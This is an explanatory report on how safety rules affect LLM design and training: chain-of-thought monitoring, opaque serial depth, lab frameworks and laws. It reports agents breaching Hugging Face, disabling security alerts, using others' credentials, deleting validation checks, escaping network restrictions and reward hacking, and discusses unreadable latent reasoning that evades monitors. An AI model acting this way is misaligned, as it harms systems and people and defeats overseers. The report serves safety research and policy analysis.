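# How safety requirements shape the architecture and training of large language models

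## How a language model is built and where safety decisions enter

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are examples. With access to software tools, they can also write and run code, search the web and carry out research tasks. The companies that build the most capable models, usually called frontier models, promise to release them only once they are safe enough. To keep that promise, a company may have to change the model's architecture, the text it learns from, or the behaviour its training rewards. It may instead leave the model unchanged and put a filter in front of it.

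### From design to release

Work on a model begins with its architecture, the fixed plan that specifies its layers, how they connect and what passes from step to step. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model processes an enormous body of text while an algorithm gradually adjusts it to predict the text better. The pretrained model continues a passage fluently but answers questions unreliably, so developers train it further. This later training, called post-training, includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and the algorithm adjusts it towards what a grader rewards. The grader may be a person, a second model, or a short program that checks whether some code runs. Improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, the German news site heise's account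 of an international scientific assessment. A safety rule that covered only pretraining would therefore miss much of the training that produces new abilities.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, closed-off computing environments without live internet access. In internal deployment, employees start using the model for practical work and can give it access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, as the Chinese technology site IT Home reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Because the model is then less isolated, OpenAI relies more on live monitoring and on alignment, the work of making a model behave as intended. In external deployment,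 customers use the model and OpenAI can still monitor their use. A developer that releases an open-weight model, whose parameters are published, cannot recall or monitor it afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in a report on safeguards that such developers may need different practices from those that sell access over the internet.

In practice, these stages overlap, and testing begins before training ends. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misbehaviour from step to step during RL and using them to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run.

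### Why one pass through a model can only go so far

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which its layers revise one after another. Nearly all frontier models use an architecture called the transformer. In a typical transformer layer, attention lets the hidden state at one position draw on information from earlier positions, and a small network then transforms the state at each position separately. Numbers called parameters, of which a large model has billions, determine how the layers do this. Training sets the parameters, and they normally stay the same from one query to the next.

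A forward pass is one run through the model's layers, from first to last. It produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

Within a pass, attention works on all positions in parallel, but the layers run in order. Layer 5 can use what layer 4 produced, but it cannot use anything layer 40 produces in the same pass. The number of layers therefore fixes the number of sequential steps, which does not grow with the length of the input. *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) makes this point when comparing transformers with older recurrent networks.

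How much this matters depends on the task. Adding 256 numbers one at a time takes 255 steps, but a machine that adds them in pairs, then adds the sums in pairs, finishes in eight rounds. Many tasks that look long can be shortened this way, though some apparently cannot. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind, gives the example of planning in settings where each decision changes the situation in which the next one arises. Under conjectures that most theorists accept, no shallow computation solves that problem in general. The researchers infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass. The theorems concern inputs that grow without bound, so they can't be used to work out how long a plan a particular model can manage, but they do explain why builders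 looked for a way around the limit.

### Why reasoning models write things down

A model can get around this limit by writing out its intermediate results. Once a result is written as a token, it enters the next forward pass at the first layer, so every layer can use it. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) compares each such token to a state that the model carries forward. It finds that a very short chain adds little power, while a chain whose length grows in proportion to the input adds a good deal. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares the process to a person jotting down working during a hard maths problem.

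A reasoning model routinely writes a chain of thought (CoT), sometimes a very long one, before it acts or answers. RL strengthened this habit. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), dates the first convincing results to mid-2023, when a project named RLSlow gave his team confidence that it could scale up the training of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought.

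Developers wanted the extra ability that reasoning gives a model, but the reasoning also helped safety. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains this benefit. In ordinary RL the grader scores only the final answer, so training puts little pressure on the reasoning to look good. The reasoning may therefore contain things that the answer would leave out, including an intention to cheat, and an overseer who reads it can catch misbehaviour early. Monitorability is the general term for how well an overseer can tell relevant facts about a model's behaviour from its reasoning, actions or internal states.

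Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's relevant reasoning might appear in the text. The model may need to write because the task is too long for its layers to handle alone, or it may tend to write because training left it with that habit. Most of the later arguments about design rely on this distinction, since the need comes from the architecture and the habit comes from training. If a developer changes the architecture so that the model needs to write less, the developer has to rely on the habit, which the researchers consider less robust. Even when the model needs to write, only some of its reasoning is guaranteed to appear in the text. The part that matters could be missing, and some harmful actions take hardly any reasoning.

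A model can also gain extra steps without writing text. A developer can run the same layers several times before the model produces a token (recurrent depth, used in "looped transformers"), or let the model carry extended reasoning from step to step in vectors of numbers (latent reasoning, informally "neuralese"). *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) treats these methods and the chain of thought as competing ways to gain extra steps. They are very different for an overseer, who cannot simply read vectors as they would read text.

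### Three places where a safety requirement can act

A requirement can act on the model's design, on its training, or on the system around it.

Design is the first stage, and mistakes in it are the hardest to undo because everything later builds on it. A rule at this stage could also be fairly precise. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure the longest chain of computation steps a model can perform before its state must pass through readable text. A company that knows the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment can calculate this figure before paying for training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures to keep reasoning readable, though this advice doesn't show what any company has built.

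Developers can also make safety decisions during training, through the data, the tasks, the rewards, and what the graders get to see. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include cleaning training datasets with AI agents and manual review, tuning graders to penalise models that exploit the test environment, and keeping automated graders from seeing the chain of thought. The reason for the last guideline is that a model rewarded for reasoning that looks harmless may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning and go on misbehaving.

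Safeguards in the system around the model leave its parameters unchanged. They include sandboxes, filters on requests and answers, access limits, and monitors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. According to IT Home, a separate mechanism can stop further output within 35 seconds of a command.

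The three places where safety decisions enter still depend on each other. A monitor that reads chains of thought is useful only if the model's design and training leave them readable. So a company that promises good monitoring is also promising, perhaps unintentionally, an architecture that keeps chains of thought readable.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies how decisions made in building a model affect two stand-ins for monitorability, both of which OpenAI calls imperfect. The first is no-CoT capability, or what a model can do without writing any reasoning down. The second is CoT controllability, or how well it can shape its written reasoning when instructed to. Monitoring gets harder as either rises. Some architectural changes raised no-CoT capability, as did better prediction of text after pretraining. RL and training on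 model-generated data could raise controllability.

| Decision | Where it acts | Safety property it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Depth: how many layers the model has | Design | No-CoT capability: more layers leave room for more unwritten steps |
| Recurrence: whether layers run repeatedly, or vectors replace written reasoning | Design | Monitorability: long reasoning may never appear as text |
| Data: human-written or model-generated text, and its quality | Training | Legibility of the reasoning, and CoT controllability |
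| Reward: what graders score and what they can see | Training | Reward hacking (exploiting the grader instead of doing the task), and how candid the written reasoning stays |
| Serving: who gets access, with which tools and monitors | Surrounding system | The chance to notice harm and stop it |

### Misuse and misalignment

Safety requirements address two dangers. One is misuse, in which a person uses the model to do harm, for instance to plan a cyberattack. The other is misalignment, in which the model itself acts against what its developers or users intended, even though nobody is trying to cause harm. In its safety report on GPT-6.2, OpenAI distinguishes "malicious misuse by human actors" from "unauthorized, misaligned model behavior", in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

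In the best-known misalignment case so far, OpenAI's own agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Other cases are almost banal. OpenAI reports that one agent switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages, and it applied that instruction to monitoring notifications too. In stress tests, models used other people's credentials to finish a task or removed validation checks that blocked them.

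Misuse and misalignment call for different remedies. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests or checking who its customers are helps against misuse, but these measures do little about an agent that attacks a server during a training run, when there is no customer. To address misalignment, developers need training that does not reward bad conduct and a way to see what the model is doing. The second need bears most directly on architecture. Capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a laboratory's policy requires stronger safeguards, apply to both dangers, because an ability to break into computers is dangerous whether a person or the model itself directs it.

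### From finished models to earlier stages

Before 2025, most practical safety work started from a model that already existed. Developers fine-tuned it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, added filters, and had testers attack it (red teaming). In July 2023 many leading companies committed to processes that included evaluations and red teaming. The UK government's survey of emerging safety processes described a wider approach on paper, in which companies would set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause development as well as deployment. Since then, more of the safety work has shifted to earlier stages, when developers design and train the model. In July 2025 Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider monitorability when choosing an architecture. That November an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described developers combining safeguards across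 training, deployment and the period after release. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. By November 2026 it had agreed to give four outside evaluators access to internal models, including unfinished versions and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Much of this record comes from OpenAI, partly because its own incidents forced it to explain itself, and other laboratories may have made such changes sooner or later than their publications suggest.

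### What would show that a requirement changed a design

Companies readily announce intentions, so an announcement alone is weak evidence. A dated decision, a drawback the company accepted, or a design it rejected would be better evidence.

In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for deployment, and it kept its largest planned RL run on hold. In September a model in training got past its network restrictions, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT Home reports. The company says this hurt its competitive position and that it did not know whether its rivals applied comparable standards, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom, in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). In return, OpenAI gained time, containment and monitoring. These events are good evidence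 that safety requirements changed a training schedule and the environment around a model, but no evidence that they changed an architecture.

The cause of a setback can also be unclear. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and, according to InfoCom, said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. Outsiders can date the decision and guess at the resulting losses, but they cannot tell from this alone which requirement, if any, led to it.

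The best evidence that safety requirements shaped a model's architecture would be a design rejected for safety reasons, but outsiders almost never see one. Companies have little reason to publish what they chose not to build. A company might also reject a design because it was slow or unstable in training, and could later present the choice as a sacrifice for safety. Convincing evidence would include the rejected alternative, the reason recorded at the time, and a measurement of the monitorability tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance accepted to keep a model monitorable. Korbak and colleagues proposed similar documentation for the opposite case, in which a developer adopts an architecture whose reasoning overseers cannot read. The developer would document that decision in the system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a laboratory publishes with a model.

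## Policy documents: what laboratories and laws require

Frontier AI companies publish safety policies that name the abilities they consider dangerous and the precautions they will take if a model acquires one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compares three early examples. All three companies planned to test for dangerous abilities, typically during training and both before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting development or deployment if their safeguards were inadequate.

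### The three company frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has four capability thresholds. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons of known kinds. It crosses the second if it could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new kinds. The third covers models that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets and enough independence that they could plausibly commit sabotage. The fourth covers models that automate research.

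Anthropic defines the fourth threshold in the most detail. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, normal progress multiplies effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by nine, so doubled progress over the same period would multiply it by about 81. The July version adds that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools only keep progress at its old pace when it would otherwise have slowed.

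For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans beside a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry. Its plans against weapons are filters, access controls, red-teaming and better security, none of which alters the model's design. At the research threshold, it plans to log all critical development work and have AI systems search the logs for problems, including training methods or data that conflict with the published constitution for its models. This plan applies to training, as does the recommendation that developers argue they have not trained dangerous goals into a model, even by accident. None of the thresholds depends on a model's architecture.

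Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. If the company wants to proceed partly because its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. The October 2024 edition of the policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks.

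OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical. Under its April 2025 edition, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, while a model rated Critical needs them during development as well. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated at this level.

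Once OpenAI thought Astra might reach the Critical level, the strictest security rules applied to the model's training and evaluation, even before the company made its final decision. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that a significant number of workloads had to wait until engineers had upgraded their environments. OpenAI also began monitoring all Astra use that involved tools. It expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary was false. These demands were substantial, but they concerned where and how OpenAI trained the model and did not require changes to its architecture.

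An internal Safety Advisory Group evaluates OpenAI's models and reports to the company's leadership and the board's Safety and Security Committee, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of the three frameworks. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

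Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. When a model reaches an earlier warning level, the company writes a response plan, and bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve it. Under the 2025 edition, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, before it releases a model that has reached a critical level. For some research abilities, it also reviews a safety case before large-scale internal use.

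On misalignment, Google DeepMind comes closer to addressing architecture than the other two laboratories. In 2025 it proposed that automated monitors could read a model's chain of thought, but acknowledged that a model may need other safeguards if it can reason effectively in ways people cannot monitor. A developer who chose an architecture that reasons at length without writing it out would therefore lose this safeguard, although Google DeepMind did not rule out such an architecture.

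### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In October 2024, Anthropic restated its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, regardless of what its competitors did. Its rewritten policy of February 2026, version 3.0, ended that commitment.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. The world could end up less safe. The company concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

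Two conditional promises to delay remain, and both apply only to models that cross the automated research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If strong evidence shows that all competitors with comparable models can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. The policy does not require a delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is arguably the most likely situation.

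Anthropic has replaced the promise with public goals, listed in a document called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal was to launch ambitious research projects on security. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic says failing to meet the goals would "reflect poorly" on it but does not treat them as hard commitments. Anthropic (2026) reports on its page of policy changes that by April 2026 it had launched the security projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

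Holden Karnofsky expected the change to upset people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, Karnofsky (2026) points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions included a warning that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He grants that readers could easily have got the impression that the company could not back out of its commitments.

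That defence is accurate about the wording, but it concedes much of the critics' case, since people had relied on a promise that was weaker than it looked. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which it had once counted as its closest ally. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends its broader strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which good practices at a leading company attract staff and customers and so push rivals to copy them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz replies that this strategy also encourages everyone to race towards superintelligence. He thinks the bargain is a poor one because the standard that Anthropic sets for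 others is "still woefully inadequate", as he writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, but accepting it means that outsiders can no longer easily check whether the company kept its word. Under the old pledge, they needed to know whether the safeguards were adequate and, if not, whether training stopped. Now they must also know how far ahead Anthropic was and what its competitors could demonstrate, and Anthropic itself expects that it will often lack the information to judge this. The policy still lets the company pause when it isn't required to, and Anthropic described its delay of pretraining in November 2026 as such a proactive step. But a laboratory that can choose whether to delay has less reason to pick an easily monitored design in advance than one that must stop when its safeguards fail.

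### Safety cases for a training run

Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. OpenAI wants documentation before any frontier RL run continues, and ideally this would be a full safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet make safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

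The argument is harder to make before an RL run than before a release, when the developer has a finished model to test. Training is about to change the model, so the developer cannot rely heavily on the model's behavior so far. OpenAI says that it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training because it is less certain then that the model is aligned.

OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Besides the rules on datasets and graders, The Indian Express reports several others that a training team would have to plan for:

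- It should track whether models recognise that they are in a test, and set levels at which this blocks the run from continuing.
- It should attack its own sandboxes and every service the model could touch, using partly trained versions of the model, after a safety analysis.
- It should store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can later alter.
- It should run live monitoring that catches most misaligned actions and can alert a person on call and pause the run.

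Under the guidelines, several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run, according to IT Home's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The reviewers would include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for a run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, which should encourage training teams to start on the safety work themselves. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The company should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, so that it could remove the effects.

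By November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases as a process. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz had been unsure whether the proposal would be enough, but thought that a full and sincere implementation would put developers far ahead of current practice.

The guidelines move the safety review from release back to training, but only as far back as the reinforcement learning (RL) stage. By then the developer has chosen the architecture and paid for pretraining. If a safety case fails because nobody can follow the model's reasoning, the team can add monitors or change the rewards, but changing the architecture would mean starting again. A sensible team would consider this before pretraining, so the guidelines may influence designs they do not mention. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has also proposed industry-wide capability limits that would apply more directly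 to models, with monitorability first among the criteria for passing the first limit.

Outside assessors might eventually provide some evidence on this point. Apollo Research, one of the four that OpenAI admitted in November, will assess whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether overseers could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. How detectable that reasoning is depends partly on architecture. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz approves of the assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

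### What the law asks

In early December 2026, the main legal duties came from the European Union and California. The table lists them alongside a state law that had not yet taken effect and two voluntary texts.

| Text | What it asks of developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Technical documentation; for models with "systemic risk", also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Duties in force since August 2025 |
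| EU Code of Practice | A detailed way to meet those duties | Voluntary; published July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework that the developer must follow, reports on new frontier models, and reports of serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plans and incident reports | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Independent assessment of safety controls, among other steps | Voluntary; signed September 2026 |

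Illinois has taken up the subject separately in SB 315.

The EU rules presume that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, whatever its architecture. Such a model falls under the stricter duties even if no one has shown that it has a dangerous ability.

Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own framework instead of following a list of required safeguards, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its framework. This gives companies a reason to promise little in the framework that the state can enforce. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their legal compliance documents separate from their main safety policies. OpenAI (2026) says that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Regulators may therefore be unable to enforce the more demanding promises.

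OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's compliance document for California and the EU, also focuses largely on release. Its risk processes apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. These allegations concern the company's conduct, and a court could accept them all without considering how models should be designed.

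The White House accord adds little that anyone could enforce. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes it as a commitment by several companies to police themselves. It had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when letting in the four outside assessors. Amodei wants legislation to go further and require risk assessments that cover models in internal use, testing by government agencies or third parties, and limits on how fast AI systems may improve their successors.

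Britain has taken a softer approach. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the government's AI Security Institute, warns that risks now emerge during development itself, but the institute offers to help write technical standards rather than seeking to impose requirements. Anthropic has also started to consider development as well as release. In October it planned a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

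### How far the texts leave design to the developer

Developers keep almost complete freedom over architecture. None of the duties described above forbids recurrence, limits a model's depth or requires it to reason in readable text. Anthropic has even moved away from specifying safeguards. Its earlier policies attached lists of controls to numbered safety levels, but it found these lists too rigid for future models and now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. This is understandable, since such a list can be out of date within a year.

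The policy documents include instructions and suggestions about training methods, whereas they regulate architecture almost entirely through outcomes. OpenAI has a guideline that graders should not see the chain of thought and a rule against live internet access in the training environment. Both restrict how a team trains a model, regardless of the results it could get another way. The EU's Code of Practice mentions filtering training data as a possible safeguard, including filtering out data that might teach a model to write unfaithful chains of thought, but developers may choose other measures.

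Even a rule about outcomes can limit design indirectly, because a developer has to show that it achieved the outcome. This gets harder as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its research threshold, but said that such decisions were becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like. When the company reviewed its first year under the policy, it also found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to write a chain of thought, so the results might have understated what the model could do. A design that makes tests easier to trust would help a developer meet these duties, whether or not a policy requires one.

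The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a record of the design. Developers must describe the model's architecture and training process in the technical documentation, including the key design choices and the reasons for them. Those reasons need not concern safety, but if a company gave up some performance for a more interpretable architecture, the documentation should explain why.

If these rules changed a model's architecture, the public would probably not find out. Developers supply the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request and need not publish it. Anthropic's external reviewers may publish their disagreements with its Risk Reports, but under its policy they must keep details such as model architecture confidential. A company could also meet nearly all the duties above by putting filters, monitors and stronger sandboxes around a model it would have built anyway. Its published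 reports could look the same whether or not it had turned down a faster design that nobody could monitor, so readers cannot tell from them whether the rules changed any design choice.

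## Theory: how architecture limits unwritten reasoning

Published policies leave architecture to the developer, so they do not show which designs would make a model harder to oversee. Developers can partly work this out from theory by estimating, before training, how long a chain of reasoning a design could carry out without writing anything down.

### Why hard tasks leave a written trace

Korbak and colleagues argued in July 2025 that the chain of thought serves as working memory, where a model keeps its intermediate conclusions. In a standard transformer, information can move up through the layers or across from earlier tokens to later ones, but it can return to a lower layer only as a written token. Reasoning that takes more sequential steps than the layers can perform therefore has to pass through the text at some point.

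This guarantees a trace, but the trace may not be readable, since a model could in principle give its tokens private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because pretraining on human writing taught them to use words much as people do. They define the externalized reasoning property this way: on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand it. The need for working memory follows from the architecture, but readability depends on training, so heavy RL could make the chain of thought unreadable without any change to the architecture.

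If a monitor finds nothing suspicious in an agent's written reasoning, that is stronger evidence against a hidden plan when the model must write out its reasoning than when it merely tends to. If a harmful act would have taken long planning, the absence of a visible plan is some evidence that there was none. The same absence is weak evidence for an act that took only a few steps, because the model could have worked them out inside a single forward pass.

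Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" when exploiting flaws in their training rewards. The researchers concede that it is unclear how much models write down their reasoning because they need to and how much out of habit, but an open admission of bad intent is useful either way. A developer can unintentionally weaken the habit, for instance by rewarding shorter reasoning.

The limit on unwritten reasoning protects people only if the worst harms require long reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues think many of them do. A model could consider many strategies in parallel within one pass. But to do something like run copies of itself inside a company without permission, it would probably have to choose one strategy and revise it repeatedly, with each revision depending on the last. Korbak and colleagues treat the question as open, and they expect more severe harms that don't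 require long reasoning as people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. For example, an agent that already has permission to delete a database could do damage without an elaborate plan.

### Measuring the longest unwritten path

Designs are hard to compare by counting layers because there is no agreed definition of a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask, for example, whether a normalisation step, which rescales the numbers between other operations, should count as one. They instead use circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory that treats the whole computation as a circuit of simple gates, each of which performs one operation on one or two numbers. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so it counts operations that must happen one after another and doesn't increase when more gates run in parallel.

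The paper's example is a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer uses a multiplication and an activation function (a simple operation on a single number), for a depth of 2. The second uses a multiplication, two rounds of pairwise addition to combine four numbers, and an activation function, for a depth of 4. The output uses a multiplication and two rounds of addition, for a depth of 3. The network's total depth is 9.

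Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth by marking certain points in the circuit as interpretable and measuring the longest path that does not pass through one. If a model reasons in ordinary text, every token is such a point, so the longest opaque path is a single forward pass, however long the chain of thought. The model can then do a great deal of sequential computation while its opaque serial depth barely changes, which is what the researchers want.

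The definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the model. It excludes absurdly large circuits, because otherwise a huge lookup table could make any function look shallow. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so researchers construct a reasonably shallow one and use its depth as an upper bound. This depth may be an overestimate, but it is still useful because it limits how much opaque sequential computation the model could perform.

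For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the bound at 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Their automatic calculator gives bounds about 28% higher than these hand calculations, but takes seconds instead of hours.

They also applied the calculator to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The model's calculated depth was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for an ordinary Gemma model that uses about as many parameters per token. The researchers infer that mixture-of-experts designs are probably shallower. However, their example had 28 layers and Gemma had 48, and they calculated its depth for much shorter text, so much of the gap comes from the example they chose.

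### Which points count as readable

Any such figure depends heavily on which points count as interpretable. To judge a point, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking whether an observer could answer questions about the model's reasoning from that point alone, or considering what training optimised it to do. They leave the decision to whoever makes the calculation, so a company could lower its figure by counting more points as interpretable.

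In September 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, proposed a more specific rule, which Sheffield and colleagues set out again in their November paper. The rule concerns where a token's meaning came from. A point in the computation counts as a readable bottleneck if it meets three conditions:

- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
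- The model can output only tokens that got their meaning from that pretraining, apart from a few markers with an obvious function.
- The developer has not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a code for something else, such as its own internal states.

The researchers add a safeguard that they think is probably redundant. During training, an algorithm traces errors back through the computation to work out how to adjust the parameters. The safeguard is that it must not trace them back through the token, because training would then shape the token to suit the next layer, and people might no longer recognise its meaning. Ordinary RL meets this requirement because errors can't be traced back through the step in which the software picks a token.

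The rule and the earlier guidance conflict on at least one kind of design, in which a model passes on a weighted mixture of several candidate tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the mixture interpretable because it consists of ordinary tokens, but Sheffield and colleagues count it as opaque because such mixtures don't occur in pretraining. If the model reasons for 1,000 steps, its opaque serial depth is 1,000 times greater when the mixtures count as opaque.

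### Working out the number

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give this approximation:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the hidden size (how many numbers each hidden state contains) and S is the length of the text in tokens. The brackets mean the logarithm is rounded up. Logarithms appear because a transformer spends most of its sequential steps adding long lists of numbers, and adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds.

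Each layer performs three such sums across the hidden state and one across its small internal network, which give the 4⌈log₂ d⌉ term. Attention adds a sum over all the tokens. The 17 covers the rest: 7 for a sum inside each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention), 2 because the internal network is four times as wide as the hidden state, and 8 for individual operations. These values assume heads of about 128 numbers and attention over the whole text.

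For a model with 60 layers and a hidden size of 8,192 processing a text of 131,072 tokens, the base-2 logarithms of the hidden size and text length are 13 and 17. Each layer therefore contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, and the model has a depth of 60 × 86 = 5,160. Doubling the number of layers would double the depth, while doubling the hidden size would add only 240 steps and doubling the length of the text would add 60.

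The same network would have very different depths if a developer built it into other designs:

| Design | Longest unwritten path | Depth in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | One forward pass | 5,160 |
| Looped transformer | One pass times the number of loops | 10,320 with two loops |
| Latent reasoning | One pass times the number of latent steps | About 5.2 million with 1,000 steps |
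| Text diffusion (revises a whole passage repeatedly), passing on only tokens | One pass | About 5,160 |
| Text diffusion, also passing on vectors | One pass times the number of revisions | About 516,000 with 100 revisions |
| Linear attention (keeps a running summary of earlier text) | One pass plus a moderate overhead | Somewhat above 5,160 |

Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model that writes out its chain of thought and has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The two-loop design is well below this ceiling, but 1,000 latent steps would produce a depth about 300 times the ceiling. The ceiling describes existing models and is not a safety limit, because nobody has shown how much depth a dangerous plan would need.

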